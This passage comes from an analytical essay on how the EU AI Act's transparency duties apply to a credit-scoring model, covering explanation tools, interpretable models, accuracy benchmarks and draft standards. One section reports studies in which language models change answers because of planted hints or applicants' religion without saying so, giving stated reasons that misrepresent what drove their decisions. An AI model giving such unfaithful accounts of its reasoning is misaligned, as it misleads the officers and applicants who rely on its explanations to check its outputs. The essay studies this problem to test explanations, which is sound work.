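Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates for younger and older people. That is good advice for an authority. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) fear that legal duties to explain will become a formality.

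This criticism applies more strongly to Article 86 than to Article 13. The bank and the applicant have opposed interests once the bank has refused the loan. The company and the bank both want a model that predicts defaults well, so their relationship is closer to cooperative, although the company would still rather not disclose the model's defects. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, so their analysis misses this difference.

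### Do explanations help people judge outputs?

Under Article 14, the officer must be able to interpret outputs correctly and avoid relying on them too much. An accurate explanation doesn't help with this if it makes the officer more willing to accept bad outputs, as seems to have happened with the Portuguese job counsellors. Several experiments from 2026 tested for this effect, mostly with explanations in ordinary language.

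The most favourable result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a margin of error from no effect to a 33% increase. In the two direct comparisons, the gains were 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong advice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) saw a prediction first and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation when the prediction was wrong, and fell from 64.81%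 to 62.04% when it was right.

People still like explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who got plain-language explanations said they used them and found them helpful, but the explanations had no effect on confidence or trust. A few participants reported catching the AI's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the evidence. A loan officer could likewise check an AI's explanation against an applicant's payslips.

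The benefit in these experiments is small at best, and it doesn't extend to spotting wrong outputs, where oversight needs it most. Experienced loan officers may do better or worse than the participants. A company that claims its tool helps loan officers interpret refusals could test that claim by giving them past cases, including some with known errors.

### Language models' stated reasons

Researchers test whether a language model's account of its own reasons is true by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

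Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 models with downloadable weights acknowledged hints that changed their answers. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the six kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for the claim that the model had given the same answer before.

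The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second way of judging the same answers raised the average to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints are part of the reason. The difference between the models' working notes and their final answers is more useful to a deployer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. A recruiter who reads only the final answer would miss most mentions of the hint.

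*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. It was less common, but still present, in models trained to reason at length before answering.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much closer to those in Annex III. They gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 CVs and 1,500 university applications. Another model suggested details that might affect the decisions, and the researchers compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one such detail. They reported a detail if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of cases where the decision changed.

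Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one version of an application, it called the debts an insurmountable concern, while in another version with identical finances it decided that good creditworthiness outweighed them. In hiring, one model favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points, and several favoured women by 3 to 5 points in some of the tests. These effects are small, and the margin of error includes zero for about a third of the reported biases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

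A rejected candidate who relied on the model's own account would not have learned any of this. The researchers found it by changing one detail and running the model again, a method that also works on the 600 trees. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes using this method to test the model's own explanations. If the model says an employment gap was decisive, someone removes the gap from the CV and checks whether the decision changes. Developers could also reward models during training for reasons that pass this check.

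### Explanation cards

The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues directly address the problem with the $14,000 advice. The advice on one card, made from German credit data, is to raise savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any higher amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job or more dependants could change the result. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same advice.

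The SHAP card is more technical. It shows a patient's SHAP values beside those of 50 similar patients, with lines marking how much the prediction can move when one input changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the chart as a forecast. A card can therefore show that an explanation is useless, which an ordinary chart does not.

The researchers argue only that cards "could help" a provider meet Article 13, because the cards explain individual outputs and state the limits of each explanation. Under Article 86, they think the bank could use a card to write its own explanation to the applicant. They leave tests with real users to future work.

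The loan card's limits are also easier to find than the credit model's would be. They come from a single decision tree, so a program can read them off the branches. The credit model adds together 600 trees, so the company would have to search for the limits by testing many cases, or use a more elaborate method.

### Scores for ten methods

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) attempts to rank explanation methods by how well they suit the Act. The researchers rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether similar cases get similar explanations. The ratings are expert opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

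They also decided which properties each provision requires, and weighted mandatory properties at 1, desirable ones at 0.75 and partial requirements at 0.5. The final score is an average over faithfulness, robustness and, for some provisions, complexity. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average to 0.80.

| Provision | Best three methods |
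|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract if-then rules from a model, and a partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average effect of one input. LIME would score 0.40 for Article 86 by the same formula.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings held, but they didn't vary the ratings, which are less certain. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for stability, for example, although the explanation-card paper shows a model for which patients of almost the same age get SHAP values with opposite signs. The legal judgments behind the scores are debatable too. DiCE gets the lowest mark for stability, which counts as mandatory under Article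 86, yet it produces the kind of explanation the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The scores are a reasonable starting point for an engineer choosing a tool, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute about whether a particular tool works.

### When a tool makes a system "sufficiently transparent"

If someone runs version 3.2 of the credit model with a balance of $6,000 and it approves the loan, then the statement "the model would have approved the loan at $6,000" is true. The theorems and experiments cast doubt only on what people infer from that statement about other applicants, later applications or why the model approves or rejects loans in general.

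A company could therefore make a good case under Article 13 if it let officers rerun a refusal with different figures, told them how far the results hold, and supplied test results for different groups of applicants. A SHAP chart with no guidance would be much harder to defend. The instructions must be clear as well as correct, and a chart isn't clear if officers regularly misread it. A language model's own account of its reasons would be weaker still unless someone had checked it against the model's behaviour.

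The evidence doesn't settle how stable an explanation has to be or what counts as the reason for a refusal. Advice that holds only for balances from $13,900 to $14,100 is nearly useless, while advice that holds for any balance above $14,000 and for the next five years is very good, and the Act sets no threshold between them. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, only many true statements about what would have changed it. If "interpret" in Article 13 requires the one true reason, no tool can supply it for the 600 trees, but a tool can supply enough true statements to use the output sensibly, if that is all the article requires.

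Testing enough changes gets harder as the number of inputs to a model grows. With three inputs, the company can try every plausible change. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations, so the company has to choose which changes to test, and an officer won't be told about the effects of combinations it didn't try.

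## Whether a strict reading would require interpretable models

A strict reader doesn't need the phrase "strictly necessary" to argue for a ban on black-box models in high-risk systems. There is a better argument in the wording of Article 13 and the evidence on explanation tools. For the refused loan, it runs like this:

1. Article 13 regulates how the software company designs its credit model, as well as what it writes in the manual.
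2. To interpret a refusal correctly, the loan officer has to know what drove it.
3. Post-hoc methods can't guarantee that knowledge.
4. Interpretable models can.
5. The company must therefore use an interpretable model, and so must every other provider of a high-risk system.

The Tech Policy Press commentary *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* similarly considers the right to an explanation feasible only with interpretable models. In *Towards transparent AI*, Moreira, Freitas and Novais see three possible outcomes if the law requires explanations of black-box outputs. Providers may fail to comply, only transparent models may be lawful, or complex models may stay lawful if they come with an explanation tool. Moreira, Freitas and Novais favour the last outcome.

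### What the loan officer has to know

Article 13 regulates design but lets the provider choose how to comply. The company could change the system's design without replacing the 600 trees, for example by displaying the estimated risk, building in an explanation tool, or letting officers rerun an application with different figures.

It is harder to say whether the officer must know what drove the refusal. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits is generally enough to interpret its outputs. On this view, only an analysis of a particular field of use could show that providers in that field need interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. Amazon and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a less demanding reading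 of the Act, were among the project's supporters. Still, the argument fits the words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" in Article 13.

Schnurr also suggests that telling people how uncertain an output is may sometimes reduce risk more than explaining the output. Suppose the officer's screen showed that the applicant's estimated risk of 14% could easily be anything from 6% to 22%. The officer would know that the true figure might be below the 10% limit, and could review the case by hand without knowing the model's reasons.

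That wouldn't help if the model assigned high confidence to a refusal that depended on the applicant's age. Article 14 lets officers overturn individual refusals, so a court could well accept that officers need the reasons for them.

But the officer needs only the facts that made a difference, here the balance and the age, not the model's internal computation. To justify a ban on uninterpretable models, a defender of the strict reading must show that nobody can reliably identify those facts without following the computation.

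### The case against black boxes

The computer scientist Rudin (2018) made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that people should build interpretable models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine instead of explaining black boxes.

Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about equally accurate:

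- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

Anyone can check such a prediction in seconds. With COMPAS, if staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires will contain at least one error, and the defendant may never find out. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because of secrecy rather than complexity.

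She also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which.

This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but much weaker against a statement about one application, such as the one about a $6,000 balance, because a single rerun can prove it.

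Rudin replies that such statements aren't enough, because officials often have to combine a model's result with facts it doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A loan officer who learns that the applicant has just inherited a house has a similar problem. Unlike the figure of 14%, a scorecard would show how many points the balance is worth, which would give the officer some idea of how much weight to give the house.

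That is an advantage of scorecards, but Article 13 requires a system that deployers can use appropriately, which may not be the most usable one available. Writing before the AI Act, Rudin observed that the EU's rules and plans called only for an explanation, not an interpretable model, and she proposed a new mandate to fill the gap.

### Do people understand interpretable models?

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes. People may still fail to understand the model. Nobody could hold in mind all 4,000 terms of the scorecard discussed earlier, although each term is simple. Schnurr cites a 2022 experiment suggesting that some interpretable models can be worse than black boxes at helping people predict outputs.

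A strict reader can answer that the 4,000-term scorecard isn't interpretable. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form is limited so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. She notes that people can handle only about seven items at once.

This reply has a drawback however "interpretable" is defined. If any model with a simple form counts, some interpretable models don't give the officer the knowledge that Article 13 is supposed to require. Counting only models that people really understand avoids this problem, but leaves fewer tasks for which a good interpretable model exists.

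Additive models are a compromise. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give the general form:

$$f(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_k(x_k)$$

Each *g* is a curve that shows how one input affects the result. The credit model would have three curves, for age, income and balance, and the bank could print them on one page. The officer could see exactly what being 32 added to the applicant's score.

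The weakness of an additive model is that the curve for one input can't depend on another input. Suppose a low balance adds 3 points of risk for older applicants and 5 for younger ones. The model has only one curve for the balance, so it adds something like 4 points for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. Modern versions fix this by adding a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and balance. A person can still read a chart of one pair, but a model with 200 such charts would have the same problem as the long scorecard.

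### Systems that no interpretable model can replace

Even if all four premises hold for credit, the conclusion is far too broad because it covers every high-risk system. The Act's high-risk rules also apply to facial recognition software, medical devices that analyse scans, and general-purpose language models built into recruitment tools. Today no interpretable model can do these jobs nearly as well.

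The legislators knew that the Act would cover black-box systems. Article 12 has special logging rules for remote biometric identification, and the 2026 amendment's list of system types used to accredit assessors includes generative AI and agents. If Article 13 banned black boxes, those provisions would apply to almost nothing, and the Court of Justice avoids readings with that effect. It would also be odd for the legislators to ban most modern AI from eight sensitive areas without naming any type of model in the articles.

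A strict reader could argue more narrowly that, because Article 13 requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency, a black box is unlawful only where an interpretable model would do the job equally well. Rudin proposed a similar mandate, which would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. She thought this would rule out commercial prediction of reoffending and "possibly credit scoring".

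The objection about face recognition doesn't defeat the narrower claim, but the text still doesn't contain it. Parliament's amendment requiring "all technical means available" came closest, but the negotiators dropped it. Article 9 might support a strict reading better, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If the 600 trees penalise young applicants in ways that are hard to detect, and a scorecard would reveal the penalty, an authority could reasonably ask why the company didn't use one. The company could answer that it had dropped age as an input and tested the model for indirect effects, which would probably be enough if the tests were good.

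### Articles 8 and 15

Providers who want to keep using black-box models often cite accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a duty to use interpretable models might force a provider to sell a less accurate system. Moreira and colleagues argue that whether transparency should take priority over accuracy in that case depends on the field and on what users expect.

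Article 15 doesn't require the highest accuracy possible. Schnurr proposes a benchmark based on the alternatives in common use. A system would have to be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as any better non-AI method commonly used for it. Established AI systems would count too, but only once their level of accuracy had been normal for a reasonable time. Under this benchmark, a bank's new scorecard could be slightly less accurate than the best model on the market and still comply.

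So Article 15 protects providers from having to use a poor interpretable model, but it doesn't give the software company a legal reason to prefer the 600 trees to a scorecard that is nearly as good.

Article 8 requires providers to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which can support arguments both for and against requiring interpretable models. Good interpretable models for tabular data are now part of the state of the art, so a provider that has never tried one is in a weak position. But the state of the art also includes very accurate models that nobody can interpret, and a provider can take interpretable models into account without adopting them.

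### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Much of the dispute depends on how large the difference in accuracy is. Rudin called the trade-off a myth for data with meaningful inputs, such as income or age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she and her colleagues found that different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. They gained more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older result that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

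Two later studies mostly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models in 68,500 runs on 20 datasets. It concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data.

Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers comparing additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 datasets. In the papers' assessments, the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model was better on 19%, the two were equal on 9%, and there was no clear conclusion on the rest. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs. The comparison slightly favors additive models, because most of the networks were small. Where the papers gave the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one.

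Newer benchmarks with stronger competitors are less favourable. Each percentage in the table below shows how much lower the error of the best method for each dataset was, on average, so a smaller number is better. The two benchmarks use different data and competitors, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Interpretable model | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
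| *TabArena* (2025) | 14.4% (explainable boosting machine) | 8.3% | 6.4% (RealMLP) |
| BeyondArena, 44 regression datasets, in *TabAbax* (2026) | 24.5% (linear model) | 7.9% | 3.5% (Kumo-Tabular) |

An explainable boosting machine is a modern additive model, while boosted trees are sums of many decision trees, like the credit model. The percentages are relative differences in error, not percentage points of accuracy. If the additive model had an error of 0.200 on a dataset, its 14.4% gap would mean that the best method had an error of about 0.171, and the boosted trees, with their 8.3% gap, would have an error of about 0.187. *TabArena* also rates methods the way chess players are rated, and the ratings imply that the boosted trees would beat the additive model on about four datasets out of five.

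The linear model in the lower row is much cruder, so 24.5% overstates the loss in performance from using a good interpretable model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when data is scarce. They lose accuracy where the result depends on many inputs acting together.

The leading methods changed quickly in 2026. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model for tables, trained in advance so that it can make predictions from a new table without separate training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), two versions of another such model lead on all 51 datasets in the TabArena benchmark, where a tuned version of CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, has a gap of 16.3%. Its gap was 7.8% in the 2025 table. The two tables may not cover exactly the same data, but much of the increase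 probably comes from stronger rivals.

If the software company rejects an additive model because it insists on the highest accuracy, it has to explain why it still sells boosted trees. It may have good reasons, such as speed, cost or long experience with the method. But then it already accepts some loss of accuracy for other benefits, and an authority could ask why interpretability isn't one of them.

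The loss of accuracy still matters, to applicants as well as to the company. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay their loans apply to the bank. If the trees wrongly refuse 700 of them and a scorecard wrongly refuses 760, choosing the scorecard because it is easier to read denies loans to 60 more people. But those it refuses would have a better chance of finding out why. Neither consideration obviously outweighs the other, and the benchmarks can't show how large the difference would be on the company's own loans.

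### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

For a given set of data, there are often many different models that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, and *L*\* is the lowest error that any available model achieves, the set of nearly equal models is

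$$R(\varepsilon)=\{\,f : L(f)\le L^{*}+\varepsilon\,\}$$

where ε is a difference too small to care about, such as half a percentage point.

This set is often large in lending for two reasons. First, chance plays a big part in who repays. Two applicants may have the same age, income and balance, and one of them later loses their job and defaults. No model that uses only those three facts can be right about both, so there are few extra patterns for a complicated model to find. Second, inputs overlap. People with high incomes tend to have higher balances and pay more rent, so a model that uses income may do as well as one that uses balance and rent.

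Companies also can't precisely measure small differences in accuracy between models. If a model is right about 80% of 2,000 past loans, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 82%. Testing two models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but a lead of half a point would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

The larger the set, the better the chance that it includes a simple model. A company can't show that it needs 600 trees just by pointing out that its training program produced 600 trees, because the program wasn't looking for anything simpler. Rudin describes programs that do look. They search for the model that minimises

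$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{\text{number of training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}$$

With λ = 0.01, the program adds another rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the predictions. Such searches can be very slow, but the search that produced the rule list for the Florida data took less than a minute.

A company would also need to test several interpretable models, not just one basic scorecard, before concluding that such models fail on its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no classification, which includes predicting whether someone will default, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties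 didn't predict which method would do best. The paper also found that some of the methods take much longer to train than others.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also produce different decisions for the same person. If two models give the same result for 94% of applicants, their results differ for 600 people in every 10,000. If the company refuses one of those people a loan, it can't truthfully claim that accuracy required the refusal, since a model with nearly the same accuracy would have approved the loan.

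None of this proves that a good simple model exists for every task. A large set may contain only complicated models, and probably does for photographs or free text. The effect weakens one excuse, and only for companies that haven't searched for a simple model. Rudin also proposed a milder mandate that would suit this situation, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Annex IV's duty to document trade-offs comes fairly close to that when a company chooses between models to comply with Article 13.

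### Credit scoring, medical imaging and recruitment

| | Credit scoring | Medical imaging | Recruitment with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly tables | Pixels | Free text |
| Can the provider check whether outputs were right? | Yes, for loans the bank granted | Often, from later tests | Hardly |
| Interpretable alternative | Scorecard or additive model | None for the whole task | Scorecard, once something has extracted the facts |
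| Legal pressure towards an interpretable model | Considerable | Slight | Moderate |

The pressure to use interpretable models is greatest in credit scoring. They already work well there, and according to Górski, financial institutions often choose simple algorithms because their staff find them easier to work with. Banks also have a duty to explain refusals. A bank may therefore choose a scorecard over a slightly more accurate black box to reduce its legal risk.

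The company could still keep the 600 trees, because three inputs are few enough to test thoroughly. With hundreds of inputs, an additive model that shows the exact contribution of each one becomes more attractive. But black boxes also tend to gain the most accuracy when there are many inputs.

Companies may resist interpretable models for commercial reasons. Rudin points out that a firm charging for each prediction could lose its profits if a few published rules did the same job. The market therefore won't necessarily produce simple models on its own, even when they are just as accurate.

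In recruitment, the provider has trouble defending a black box on grounds of accuracy, because it is hard to say what an accurate output would be. Schnurr notes that it is unclear on what basis, or from whose point of view, to judge whether an employer picked the right candidate. A firm that can't show that its language model chooses better people than a scorecard has little justification for the loss of transparency.

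A scorecard can't read a CV, however. The firm could have the language model fill in a form with the candidate's degree and years of experience, then use a scorecard to award the points. The language model would remain a black box, but the candidate could check the form against the CV and notice, for example, that it listed two years of experience instead of three. Anyone the firm showed the scorecard to could see how it awarded the points. Schnurr mentions promising early research on using language models to improve interpretable models.

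This arrangement has drawbacks too. The firm would have to decide in advance what it is looking for, and a candidate with an unusual career might do worse on the form than with a reader who could see the value of that career. Article 13 doesn't require the firm to split the task, but doing so would make it much easier for the firm to show that the employer's staff can interpret a rejection.

In medical imaging, the law is unlikely to push providers away from black-box models for now. A scan contains too many pixels for a scorecard, and a less accurate model could miss tumours. The doctor can also check the model's output against the same scan, and a biopsy may later show whether that output was correct, whereas a loan officer has no comparable way to check a refusal.

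Opacity still causes problems. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. The researchers noticed this, but a hospital might not have. Rudin believes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the mistake, so the example supports examining the model more than banning it. The Act's testing and oversight requirements already encourage providers to do this.

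Rudin also thinks that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a model compare parts of a new image with past cases. If such models become as accurate as the best black boxes and doctors find them easier to check, they will become part of the state of the art that Article 8 requires providers to take into account. The size of the image would then not be a good enough reason for a manufacturer to ignore them.

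## Who decides how much transparency is enough

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but the Act doesn't define how much transparency is sufficient. The software company will decide first, when it puts the credit model on sale in 2028. By then, European standards and Commission guidelines may have narrowed its options. An authority can later disagree with the company, and the courts make the final decision.

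### The company's own assessment

Before it sells the system, the company has to complete a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, it does this alone, following Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. It has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

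Suppose the company gives 40 loan officers some past refusals, lets them rerun each case with different figures, and asks which input made the difference. If 34 of them get most cases right, the company has useful evidence that officers can interpret the model's output. But the Act sets no pass mark, so the company has to judge for itself whether 34 is enough. It could also decide that officers don't need to know which input mattered, and skip the test.

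Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, considers this reliance on companies' own checks a weakness of the Act. Medical software that recommends treatments needs an outside assessor, while software that helps decide on social benefits doesn't, although the risks may be comparable. Outside assessors wouldn't have a pass mark for transparency either, but they would see how many companies' systems had dealt with the question of how much is enough. The limit on outside assessment may be temporary, since Recital 125 describes it as suitable for "an initial phase" and the Commission can extend outside assessment to more systems.

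### Harmonised standards and the presumption of compliance

According to the European Commission, the Act sets the required results and leaves "the concrete technical solutions and operationalisation" largely to industry-driven standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the August 2025 deadline. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

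A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on it is a harmonised standard, and under Article 40 authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. If a standard dealt only with the contents of the manual, following it would not prove that the company had designed its credit model to be transparent enough.

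Standards are voluntary. A company that doesn't follow them must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, the solutions it used instead. It must also persuade the authority with its own evidence, such as the test with the 40 officers. A company that followed the standard can point to the citation, and the authority has to explain why the system falls short anyway. The difference is larger for biometric systems, because only a provider that has fully applied the relevant standards may assess its own system.

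The Commission can also write "common specifications" under Article 41 if the standards bodies fail to produce standards or produce inadequate ones. These would be harder to depart from than standards, because a company that did so would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent.

### The draft standards

The standard closest to Articles 12 to 14 is prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft. It began as a single text on logging, transparency and human oversight, which is how the Serbian standards institute describes it in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025). JTC 21 has since divided it:

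| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Public enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | Listed as a project, with no enquiry date |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |

After an enquiry, the committee revises the draft and the national standards bodies vote on it. None of the three parts yet gives a presumption of compliance.

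CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), supports the view that traceability under Article 12 concerns events. Its clauses cover how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events help with monitoring or reveal a substantial modification. The draft refers to "levels of traceability", but connects them to general requirements for logging. No clause heading mentions explanation methods or a type of model.

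The oversight draft addresses the dispute more directly. The contents list in the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". The clause is about a page long and has two parts, one on support for the people who oversee the system and one on their training material. It could require a provider to supply a tool or only to consider one. Much would depend on whether it uses "shall", which marks a requirement in standards, or "should", which marks a recommendation. The heading doesn't name a method, and nothing in the outline points to interpretable models. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. If it requires tests with real users, it could help loan officers more than a requirement to attach a SHAP chart would.

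The part on transparency matters most for Article 13 and is the least advanced. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives an abstract that lists terminology, requirements and guidance as its contents but describes none of them. The numbering of the parts is also unsettled. In March 2026, transparency still shared Part 3 with oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and some national catalogues list a part on accuracy and robustness as Part 2.

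International standards bodies are working on the same subjects. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO and IEC supply the technical foundations, while the European standards connect them to the Act. The ISO/IEC logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and the European draft on logging refers to it. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a transparency taxonomy that Europe has adopted as a standard, gives companies and customers a shared vocabulary but leaves the choice of measures to them. Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability* also lists ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on "objectives and approaches" for explainability, among the standards to consider. A company can cite these documents as evidence of the state of the art, but an ISO document creates no presumption of conformity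 with the Act unless the Commission cites a European version of it.

### Private bodies and a question of rights

Söderlund expects CEN and CENELEC to play "the decisive role" in defining what counts as a black box and as sufficiently transparent. Critics object that this is a political decision about people's rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that standards and CE marking are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights and that the standards bodies lack legitimacy. Engineers can measure how hot a toaster gets, and people broadly agree that it shouldn't burn anyone, but there is no such agreement on how much a loan officer should know before upholding a refusal.

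In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She added that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to prove compliance.

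The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it controls the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. It can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet the Act's requirements. After citation, Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. But its officials don't draft the standards, and it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as it complies with the law. The campaigners had asked for the committee's minutes and the experts' affiliations, but the Commission's digital department said it didn't receive the minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations.

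The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request concerns how the committee works, not how transparent an AI system must be, and the Commission isn't legally bound to follow it.

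The objection is strongest where a standard would set a threshold, such as how often an explanation may mislead an officer, and weak against rules on storing logs. The Commission's review is a real safeguard, but it works best against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act, and a word as vague as "sufficiently" is hard to contradict. The committee may also avoid setting a threshold. The oversight draft has clauses on identifying risks and on selecting and documenting measures, and a standard made up mainly of such steps would leave the decision to the software company.

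### Guidelines and rules for each sector

Under Article 96, the Commission must write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. The guidelines can't bind a court, but an authority would find it awkward to fine a company for following them. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised many guidelines for 2026, including some on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the chain from provider to deployer. The draft of May 2026 covers only classification. It can help the company confirm that its credit model is high-risk, but it leaves the meaning of "sufficiently transparent" to the guidelines on the requirements.

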